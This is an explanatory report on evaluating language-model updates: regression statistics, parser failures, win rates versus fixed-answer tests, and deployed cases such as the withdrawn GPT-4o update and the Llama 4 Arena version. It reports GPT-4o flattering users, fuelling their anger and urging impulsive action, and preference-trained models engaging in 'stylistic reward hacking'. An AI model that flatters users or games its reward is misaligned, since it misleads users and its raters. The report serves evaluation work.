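Teams use fixed-answer tests in regression checks because post-training can sometimes damage older abilities. Comparing two versions is easier than measuring an ability in absolute terms, since a faulty question often affects both versions equally. The comparison still needs some care:

1. **Choose the tests.** They should cover abilities that users depend on, including some that the new training didn't target. The team should look for wrong answers in the key and keep some questions private.
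2. **Freeze the set-up.** The prompts, model settings, length limits and the program that reads the answers should be identical for both versions.
3. **Run both versions on the same items.** An old score from a leaderboard isn't an adequate substitute, because the set-up may have changed.
4. **Count the items lost and gained.** A lost item is one that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A gained item is the reverse.
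5. **Apply a threshold chosen beforehand.** The team should decide how large a loss would stop a release before it sees any results.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows why the second step matters. In November 2025, Epoch raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold because more and more models were hitting it, then reran only a selection of recent, high-scoring models. Comparing a new model version under the larger limit with an old version under the smaller one would have mixed differences in ability with the effect of the limit.

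### A two-point fall on 500 items

Suppose a team runs both versions of its assistant on 500 questions, with these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 370 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 20 | 80 |

The old version scores 80% and the new one 78%. Only the 30 lost items and the 20 gained help to show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each changed item would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual split would then be:

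χ² = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2

This gives a p-value of about 0.16. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 16% of the time, so the test doesn't show a loss at the usual 0.05 level.

It also doesn't rule out a loss. The outcome changed on 10% of the questions, so the formula for two win rates on shared prompts gives a standard error of √(0.10 / 500), or about 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the true change runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8. If the team had decided to accept a loss of up to three points, the result would be inconclusive, since the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable losses. The team would need about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point loss when the outcome changes on 10% of them.

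The same two-point fall would be much stronger evidence if the new version had lost 10 items and gained none, because the p-value would then be about 0.002. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two scores alone, 80% and 78%. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test, which tests only for losses and calculates the coin-toss probability directly. With 30 questions lost and 20 gained, the p-value is about 0.10. A team should choose the one-sided test before seeing the results, because switching to it afterwards makes a loss look more convincing than it is.

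Results on individual items can also change when the model does not. Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, once through the web app and once through its usual set-up. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems each time but eight different problems in total. It therefore solved two problems in each run that it missed in the other, though the difference in set-up may have contributed. A team can measure this variation by running the old version twice. If 40 items change between those identical runs, 50 changes between the old and new versions may mostly reflect the same variation.

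An unchanged score can hide regressions. If a new version loses 50 items and gains 50 others, its score stays the same, but users who relied on the lost ones could be worse off. *When LLMs get significantly worse* discusses an earlier criticism of this kind, that compressed models with accuracy within 2% of the original still behaved differently. It makes sense to sort the lost items by subject to see whether they cluster. Fifty losses spread evenly over every subject may be mostly noise, but if 40 of them are in chemistry, those probably aren't.

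### Running 20 tests at once

Most regression checks involve several tests, which makes false alarms likely. If the two versions are equally good at everything and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one significant change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the tests are two-sided, half of the false alarms will be apparent gains, but the chance of at least one apparent loss is still 40%.

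A simple remedy is to divide the 5% limit by the number of tests, so each result needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm to 5%, but it makes real losses harder to detect. If 10% of 500 items change, the score would have to fall by about 4.3 points, instead of 2.8, to count as significant.

It is often better to use the usual limit as a first screen and then rerun any test that shows a loss, using fresh questions. A real loss should reappear, but a false alarm probably won't. The questions need to be fresh because the original ones were partly selected for having gone badly.

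The team can also add up the lost and gained items over all 20 tests. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, which is small enough to detect a small general decline. But a serious loss in one subject would be diluted in the total, so the total can't replace the individual results.

### When the parser misses the answer

To score a reply, a program first has to find the answer in it. This step, called parsing, is simple when the reply is a single letter. Post-training often makes replies longer and more conversational, and the parser may then read the wrong part or find no answer.

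A standard parser for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options labelled A to J, first looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter. If this pattern and the next one fail, the parser takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J, according to *ABCD* (2026). Suppose an assistant replies, "The right choice is C. I hope this helps!" The parser records the answer as I instead of C, because the word "I" is the last standalone letter in that range.

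*Grading the Grader* (2026) documents a case in which a parser marked a correct answer wrong. A data-analysis system had to calculate a probability to two decimal places and correctly printed 0.61. It had also printed the first rows of a large table, and the parser read the code instead of the result, taking the 2 from the command that rounded the number to two places.

Pattern-matching fails much more often on some models' replies than on others'. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that it failed on 26.0% of replies to MMLU-Pro from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, 47.4% from the 3-billion version and 6.0% from the 70-billion version. If the marking program counts failures as wrong, the 3-billion model can't score above 52.6%, even if all its answers are correct. A developer who compared the two smaller models could mistake a difference in formatting for a difference in how many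 questions they answer correctly.

Statistical tests can't distinguish parsing failures from wrong answers. Suppose two versions of an assistant answer the same 400 of 500 questions correctly, but the parser can't read 25 of the new version's replies, including 20 correct ones. The new version's score falls from 80% to 76%. Because it has lost 20 items and gained none, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.000002, even though the drop comes entirely from the format of the replies.

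Leaving out the unreadable replies would bring the new version back to 80% here, but doing so can also inflate a score. If all 25 had come from questions the new version couldn't answer, leaving them out would raise its score to 84%. Some evaluators fill in a random answer instead, which adds noise. Whichever rule a team uses, it should report each version's rate of unreadable replies next to its score. If those rates differ, the scores may not be comparable.

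Checking a parser by hand doesn't take long. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked its parser on a sample of 500 replies and found that it extracted answers from 98.7%. Of the failures, 47% contained contradictory answers and 31% had the answer buried in very long text. For a regression check, the 30 lost items are the best place to start, since a person can read them in about an hour. If many contain the right answer, the team should repair the parser and rescore the saved replies from both versions.

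A formatting failure is sometimes a real fault in the model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) found that most extraction failures came from replies without the required box around the final answer. A human reader wouldn't mind the missing box, but a program that relies on it might stop working. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately and allowing the model another try, which helps to distinguish formatting failures from failures at the task itself.

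Technical failures can also look like lost ability. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted such problems as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. A team should rerun such items before counting them as losses.

### What a clean check shows

A regression check is clean if it finds no significant loss, but a small check will be clean almost whatever has changed. Suppose five results change on a 50-item check, all of them losses. The score has fallen by 10 points, yet the exact two-sided McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.06. A clean result is informative only if the check had enough questions to rule out a loss that the team cares about. With 2,000 items, 100 lost and 100 gained, the 95% interval for the change in score extends about 1.4 points either side of zero, so the team could reasonably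 rule out a three-point loss on this kind of question.

That conclusion covers only the ability that the questions measure. Contamination weakens it further, because both versions may have memorized answers during the pretraining they share. The new version could then keep its score on familiar questions while getting worse at unfamiliar ones. Private questions written after pretraining are better evidence, especially if they resemble what the assistant's users ask.

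Finding no regressions on 20 tests also doesn't rule out regressions in abilities that none of them covers. An assistant could answer mathematics and programming questions as well as before but have become worse at remembering an instruction from earlier in a conversation, or at admitting that it doesn't know something. Adding more arithmetic questions would make the arithmetic score more precise, but it wouldn't make either fault easier to find.

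## When win rates and test scores disagree about the same model

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested two assistants built on LLaMA-7B. Alpaca-7B was trained on 4.4 million tokens of examples, and one version of Vicuna-7B on 4.8 million tokens, or about 3,000 conversations. Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench (5.95 against 4.54), but Alpaca scored higher on MMLU (40.1% against 37.3%).

Neither gap looks like chance. The MT-Bench gap is about 226 points spread over 160 answers, and MMLU has about 14,000 questions, enough to detect a difference of little more than one point. Neither assistant had lost knowledge, since LLaMA-7B scored only 35.2% on MMLU before any post-training. They had improved by different amounts in different respects, as other models from the same study make clearer:

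| Model | Post-training text | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2% | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million tokens | 40.1% | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, small selection | 4.8 million tokens | 37.3% | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million tokens | 47.1% | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0% | 2.61 |

Training Vicuna-7B on 77 times as much text raised its MMLU score by ten points but barely changed its MT-Bench score. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a few good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, without adding much knowledge. "Style" probably understates the change, because LLaMA-13B scored about the same on MMLU as the fully trained Vicuna-7B, yet failed to explain how bond purchases affect daily life.

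### Correlations between benchmarks

In a 2024 study of style and substance, Feuer and colleagues looked for the same disagreement among eight leading models. They used two collections of fixed-answer tests, Stanford's HELM and Abacus AI's LiveBench, along with Arena-Hard and Arena. The correlations below come from their study, and the intervals come from the standard formula for eight data points.

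| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The fixed-answer tests agree best with each other, and the AI judge agrees best with human voters. But with only eight models, the correlation of 0.40 is consistent with anything from a moderate negative to a strong positive relationship. All eight models were also strong, which tends to lower correlations. These figures can't support the claim in the paper's abstract that judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following.

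Even a precise correlation would not show which kind of benchmark to trust, as Feuer and colleagues acknowledge. Training experiments are more informative because they test the same model before and after a known change.

### What preference optimisation changed on SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, which together contain about 152,000 questions. It gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The world knowledge score also covers coding, mathematics and reasoning, and more than half its questions come from MMLU-Pro.

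Researchers took three models, each trained on a different set of example answers (Tulu, Magpie or UltraChat), and trained them further with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same collection of preference pairs. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Example answers | Arena-Hard win rate | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
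|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Win rates rose by 5 to 23 points while knowledge scores fell by 1 to 2, a small loss but larger than the margin of about half a point. The changes in instruction following are all within a margin of about 3.5 points, so it's unclear whether that ability improved. Safety clearly improved only for the Magpie model. The UltraChat row is uncertain because elsewhere the paper lists a starting win rate of 4.4 and a final safety score of 46.8 for that model. Those figures would double its win-rate gain and turn its safety gain into a loss.

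After DPO, the Magpie model led the Tulu model by 28 points on Arena-Hard but scored lower on all three fixed-answer measures. A team that looked only at win rates would have chosen Magpie. Feuer and colleagues describe one of their 8-billion-parameter models, which had ranked above GPT-4, as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, and call this "stylistic reward hacking".

They also tried four other preference-optimisation methods on the UltraChat model. IPO had the highest win rate (15.7%) and the lowest knowledge score (21.3), and DPO had the second-highest win rate and the second-lowest knowledge score. ORPO raised the win rate from 4.4% to 11.5% without lowering the knowledge score, so the loss isn't inevitable, but the safety score fell by almost five points. Five methods on one small model are too few to establish a general trade-off.

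### The alignment tax

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar trade-off in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to give answers people preferred. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But preference training lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French. The researchers called this an "alignment tax".

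The InstructGPT researchers reduced the drop in test scores by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. Scores rose on every affected test, and HellaSwag surpassed GPT-3's level, while raters liked the answers as much as before. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged behind GPT-3's. The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. This reduced the preference gain much more, and DROP and SQuAD scores never fully recovered.

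According to *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), developers who train models to reason often weaken or remove the KL penalty to encourage exploration, which could make forgetting worse.

Later papers on preference optimisation often report AI-judge win rates beside scores on fixed-answer tests, so readers can check for an alignment tax themselves. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a variant of DPO and applied it to four small models. Its main results are win rates, and its fixed-answer scores are in an appendix.

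| Starting model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 8.4% → 21.5% | 60.1% → 59.2% | 28.1% → 22.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 17.1% → 32.1% | 60.4% → 60.5% | 40.5% → 35.3% |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 6.2% → 22.0% | 64.9% → 64.0% | 46.3% → 31.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 26.0% → 44.7% | 67.1% → 65.6% | 68.7% → 50.7% |

Knowledge scores barely changed, but arithmetic scores on GSM8K fell in all four cases, by as much as 18 points. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so even the smallest drop is larger than chance would normally produce. An average would have hidden most of this decline. Llama-3-Instruct's mean score over the paper's six fixed-answer tests fell by only 1.6 points, partly because its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by nine.

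The AI-judged benchmarks also gave conflicting results. After SimPO training, Llama-3-Instruct's AlpacaEval win rate was almost 19 points higher, but its average MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 8.0. *SimPO* attributes the discrepancy to MT-Bench's poor ability to separate similar models.

### Why arithmetic might fall

*SimPO* suggests several explanations for the lower GSM8K scores. The choice of training data or training settings may have been poor. The evaluation may have used the wrong chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Or the fault may lie in the training objective. For DPO, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

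loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave it, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it falls even if training makes the preferred answer half as likely, provided the rejected answer becomes, say, an eighth as likely. A drop in the preferred answer's probability is a particular risk in arithmetic, where "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5" differ by one token and lowering the probability of one can easily lower the other.

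The paper's results fit this explanation fairly well. Four of the nine methods it compares (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) add a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. On Llama-3-Instruct, these four lost 1.3 to 4.1 points on GSM8K, while the five without such a term lost 10.5 to 24.8. The difference between the two groups is equally clear on Llama-3-Base, but not on the two Mistral models.

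However, on Llama-3-Instruct the same four methods also raised the win rate least, by 0.9 to 5.3 points, compared with 7.1 to 18.7 for the others. They may have preserved more of the model's arithmetic ability because they changed the model less. A wrong template or a failing parser could produce the same pattern, since the methods that changed the model's style most would also be most likely to break the expected format. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would probably have shown which explanation was right, but the paper doesn't report such a check.

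### Training on Arena's own prompts

Researchers who audited Arena in 2025 tested whether access to its data helps a developer score well. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena conversations. GPT-4o then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts.

| Share of training data from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
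|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. The auditors took this as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. They also raised the possibility of overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a test instead of the skill it is meant to measure.

The MMLU column is weak evidence of harm. If Arena data damaged knowledge, the model with 70% Arena data should have scored lower than the model with 30%, but it scored higher. The researchers trained each mixture only once, and two runs of the same recipe can easily differ by a point or so.

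The win-rate column doesn't prove overfitting either. Arena-Hard consists of prompts from Arena users, so a model trained on what those users ask should do better on it. The gain would mean little if it came from near-copies of the test prompts. The auditors found that 7.3% of the prompts sent to Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so some overlap between months is normal. A team could find out how far the improvement extends by having people compare the three models on prompts from its own users.

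### How much models forget

The studies so far mostly tested one or two abilities on small models. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) trained seven assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical material. It then tested each on 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, default behaviour and the ability to carry out instructions. All changes are relative, so a 10% loss means a fall from, say, 50 to 45.

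Training on example answers lowered scores the most, by 12.7% on average in a comparison under matched conditions, against 2.7% for DPO. Applying DPO afterwards recovered some of the loss. Llama models, for instance, were 13.5% worse at following instructions after training on examples, but only 1.7% worse after DPO was added.

Standard tests did not detect some large changes in performance. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on a test of instruction following, but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests. A regression check that used only the first two tests would have missed that loss.

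Thede and colleagues count changes in default style as forgetting, so their averages need careful interpretation. Training on examples made Llama and Gemma answers more than a third shorter by the study's measure and cut their use of bullet points, tables and similar formatting by more than 40%. Some users would call that an improvement, and the researchers say that not every change is harmful. But a judge that favours long, formatted answers would probably penalise these models, so the same preference that raised win rates in the DPO experiments could lower them here.

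Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared almost 30 released models with the versions they were trained from, counting the questions each model started getting wrong and those it started getting right. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models generally forgot less. Briefly training an existing assistant to reason caused little forgetting or improvement.

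Counting lost questions exaggerates forgetting on multiple-choice tests, because a model may have guessed some of them correctly before. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many losses are only lost luck:

losses from luck = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Here a_before and a_after are the two accuracies and k is the number of options. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the old model probably guessed about 6.7% of the questions correctly, and the formula attributes 2% of all questions to lost luck. (The paper's worked example subtracts about 4%, which its formula doesn't reproduce.) The correction is probably too small because it treats the old model's guesses as unrelated to what the new model knows. The new model will often have to guess on the same questions, and those guesses will be wrong three times in four. If it had to guess again on all of the questions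 the old model guessed correctly, lost luck would account for about 5% of all questions.

Some of the remaining loss also comes from answer format rather than forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that answered general questions with code, and reasoning models that gave a number where the test required a letter. They warn that the results for these models depend heavily on how the software extracts the answer.

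The two studies differ partly because they started from different kinds of models. Thede and colleagues gave further training to finished assistants, which already had assistant behaviour that could be lost. For their instruction-tuning results, Harmon and colleagues started from models that had only learned to predict text, so there was little assistant behaviour to damage. Harmon and colleagues also measured whether answers were right or wrong, rather than their length or formatting.

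How much a model forgets also depends on the type of training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, causes less forgetting than training on example answers. Thede and colleagues found that one such method, GRPO, caused about as little forgetting on average as DPO, although some models became noticeably worse at following instructions.

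DPO lowered test scores only slightly on average in the 2026 study, but in *SimPO* it lowered Llama-3-Instruct's GSM8K score by 19 points. The studies used different data, models and scoring, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for preference optimisation in general. A team has to measure the drop in its own training run.

### Whether a better-liked answer is a better answer

Defenders of win rates can reply that a flat knowledge score is no objection, because people don't use an assistant to pass MMLU. If people like the new answers better, they would say, the assistant has improved, whether or not it knows more.

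InstructGPT is good evidence that public tests can miss much of what users ask for. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while the question answering and classification that public tests measure made up about 18%. Versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public test tasks, won less than 30% of comparisons with a baseline trained on human-written examples. InstructGPT won 73% against the same baseline. It also made up information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text.

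Raters preferred the outputs of even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model almost certainly had less knowledge, but GPT-3 often failed to follow the request, and its extra knowledge was of little use when it did. For example, GPT-3 answered a question about a piece of code with a list of multiple-choice options.

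The reply is weaker when both versions are already competent assistants. If both answer the question, the preference between them may depend more on tone, length and layout. These can still be useful, since a clear layout saves the reader time. But errors that readers don't notice may have little effect on the preference. In the altered-answer experiments, a judge lowered an assistant's score only slightly when every answer contained an important mistake, and people who vote without checking could do the same.

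Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether people would keep their preference after checking the answers. A team can test this by having two groups rate the same pairs of answers, one voting as users normally do and the other looking up the facts first. The gain is real for those prompts if both groups prefer the new version, but if only the first group does, the team has trained its assistant to be persuasive.

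### Finding the cause

When a win rate and a test score disagree, there are five main possibilities:

- The judge is rewarding style.
- The instruments measure different things, and both are right.
- The model has lost an ability.
- The parser or the prompt format is at fault.
- One of the differences is noise.

Win rates and test scores may disagree for more than one reason. The pattern of results narrows down the possible reasons, and a fairly easy check can usually tell the remaining ones apart.

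| Pattern | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate up, tests flat | The judge likes the new style, or the answers improved in ways the tests don't cover | Judge the answers again with formatting removed and lengths matched, then have people compare a sample after checking the facts |
| Win rate up, tests down | The model lost an ability, or the software misread its replies | Read the lost items, correct the parser or template, rescore both versions, and confirm any remaining loss on fresh questions |
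| Tests up, win rate flat | The judged prompts don't need the new ability, the judge can't recognise correct answers, a worse style cancels the gain, or the test questions leaked into training | Run private questions, then compare win rates on prompts that need the ability, with and without a reference answer for the judge |

It makes sense to check for noise first, because that needs no new data. A two-point rise in win rate on 805 shared prompts doesn't need an explanation until a second run confirms it. The next step is to read the lost items, which can show that an apparent loss isn't real.

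Suppose a new version beats the old one on 58% of 805 prompts, but scores four points lower on a 500-question mathematics test, missing 45 questions the old version got right and gaining 25 it got wrong. Both results are statistically significant. The team reads the new version's responses to the 45 lost questions and finds that 18 contain the right answer in a form the parser couldn't read. After the team repairs the parser and rescores both versions, 27 questions are lost and 25 gained. Most of the apparent loss is gone, though a test of this size could still miss a real fall of two or three points.

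The team then removes the headings and bullet points from both versions' answers and runs the judge again. The new version's win rate drops to 53%, no longer clearly above an even split, so formatting accounts for much of its lead. That preference could be a quirk of the judge or one that users share, so the team shows people 200 of the original pairs. People prefer the new version in 118 of them (59%, plus or minus about seven points), so they apparently like the formatting too. The team can report that people prefer how the new version presents its answers, but it has no good evidence that the new version is better at mathematics.

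## What pre-release evaluations missed in deployed models

In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to ChatGPT four days after starting to release it, because the new version flattered its users. The update had done well in offline tests and in a trial with real users. Other developers have since described cases in which their evaluations failed to show that their assistants had gotten worse.

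Accounts like these help explain how a fault gets past testing, but they can't show how often this happens, because companies publish them when something has gone wrong. Companies rarely write about a launch that went well, as the tests predicted, and the public seldom hears about a bad version that testing stopped. Companies also choose what to disclose about their mistakes. OpenAI had released five major updates to the same model in about a year but described the testing of only one in detail.

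### Flattery in GPT-4o

The withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a new reward signal to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. The signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

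The model's sycophancy, or tendency to tell people what pleases them, went beyond compliments. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It published this explanation a week after the release and called it an early assessment, so the cause is less certain than the sequence of events.

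Before launch, the update went through four kinds of checks. One was an A/B test, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
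| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some found it slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The update had good results, but a few testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI released it anyway, mainly because the trial users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

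OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial couldn't correct the offline tests because it was biased in the same direction. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and they rate those answers before any harm from bad advice appears. OpenAI had also trained the model partly to earn good thumbs ratings, then used those ratings as one of the trial's measures. A high approval rate was therefore weak evidence that the answers had improved, and a larger trial would not have removed the bias.

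A fairly simple test could have measured sycophancy directly. A team can take 500 questions that both versions answer correctly, add a user remark that suggests a wrong answer, and count how often each version changes its answer to agree. If the old version changes 5% of its answers and the new one changes 15%, the new version is clearly more sycophantic, whatever its win rate. This test would miss less factual kinds of sycophancy, such as encouraging someone's anger. Testing for those requires specially written conversations and graders who know what to look for.

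The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, though some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. It's hard to know how much weight their doubts deserved at the time, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they often do, the company can learn little from a vague objection.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and publish known limitations even for small updates. The change to the blocking rule matters most because OpenAI had already measured some of this behaviour, including hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to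 stop a release.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A score can also mislead if it comes from a different version of the model than the one released. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, above GPT-4o's and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that people then discovered the version on Arena wasn't the one Meta had released. Meta had described the Arena entry as an "experimental chat version", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, but many readers had evidently missed this.

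| Version | Ranking | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental chat version | Arena | 2nd |
| Experimental chat version | Arena, with style control | 5th |
| Released version | Arena | 32nd |
| Released version | Epoch AI's benchmark index | 15th of 101 |

The index rank comes from Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* and is as of release. It isn't directly comparable with the Arena ranks because the two lists contain different models. Many models on Arena also had similar scores, which makes the fall from 2nd to 32nd look larger than it was.

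Style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting, moved the experimental version down only three places. If length and formatting had been its only advantage, the correction should have brought it much closer to the released version, so Meta had probably changed something else that voters liked, such as the tone. The votes don't measure whether that change also made the answers more useful.

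Meta replied that it had been experimenting. Arena said, in a response Willison reproduced, that Meta's reading of the rules didn't match what Arena expected of developers. Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, added the released version to the leaderboard and said it would tighten its policies.

A team makes the same mistake on a smaller scale if it measures its assistant's win rate and then shortens the system prompt or compresses the model before launch.

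### Publishing the best of many scores

Meta tried many other versions before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 of its models on Arena under anonymous names in March 2025, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten models on the main site between January and March. Arena let these companies test several versions in private and didn't require them to publish the scores.

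Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Each score is the model's true strength plus some luck from the particular votes it received, and the version with the highest score will usually be one that was lucky. For N equally strong versions whose luck is independent, the average effect is:

expected best score = true score + c_N × standard error

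The constant c_N is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The table below uses a standard error of 11 points, roughly the value reported in the audit for its own submitted models.

| Versions tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
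| 27 | 22 points |

Voters prefer a model with a 22-point lead about 53% of the time, so the inflation is small in terms of quality, but it can still change the order of closely ranked models. When the auditors submitted two identical copies of a small vision model, Aya-Vision-8B, chance alone produced a 17-point gap between their scores (1052 and 1069), with four other models in between.

They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. That gap is slightly larger than luck would normally produce, so voters probably preferred one version. The paper's simulations of versions that differ in quality are less useful because it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions but only about 50 from testing 20, and these figures conflict.

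Many of the auditors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had its own models on Arena. They disclosed this, and their affiliation doesn't affect whether the argument about luck is sound.

Arena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that this didn't address the main point, which was that a company could test dozens of models and keep only the best result. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 case a few weeks earlier, when the listed model wasn't the released one. According to The Decoder, Arena added that it tried to meet every company's testing requests, and it disputed the claim that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage.

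LMArena argued in a longer response, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. It had been listing privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. For companies that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 more votes after its release.

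New votes reduce how much luck inflates the winner's score, because they play no part in choosing the winner. But if the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones removes only half of the inflation, and removing three quarters takes 6,000 new votes. Discarding the votes used to choose the winner would remove all of it at once. The rule also lets a company test ten versions without any indication of this alongside the score.

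If a company tries 27 versions of a model and keeps the one whose manner voters like most, even unlimited new votes wouldn't change its score, because voters really do prefer it. The model may still be no better at the user's task. The experiment in which training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate without improving its MMLU score raises the same concern.

Teams that never submit anything to Arena face the same selection effect. Suppose a team judges ten equally good versions of a model on the same 500 prompts, and any two versions get different results on 20% of the prompts. The top-scoring version's win rate will be about two percentage points too high on average. The team can avoid this by testing the chosen version on new prompts and reporting only that result.

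### Degraded Claude responses in 2025

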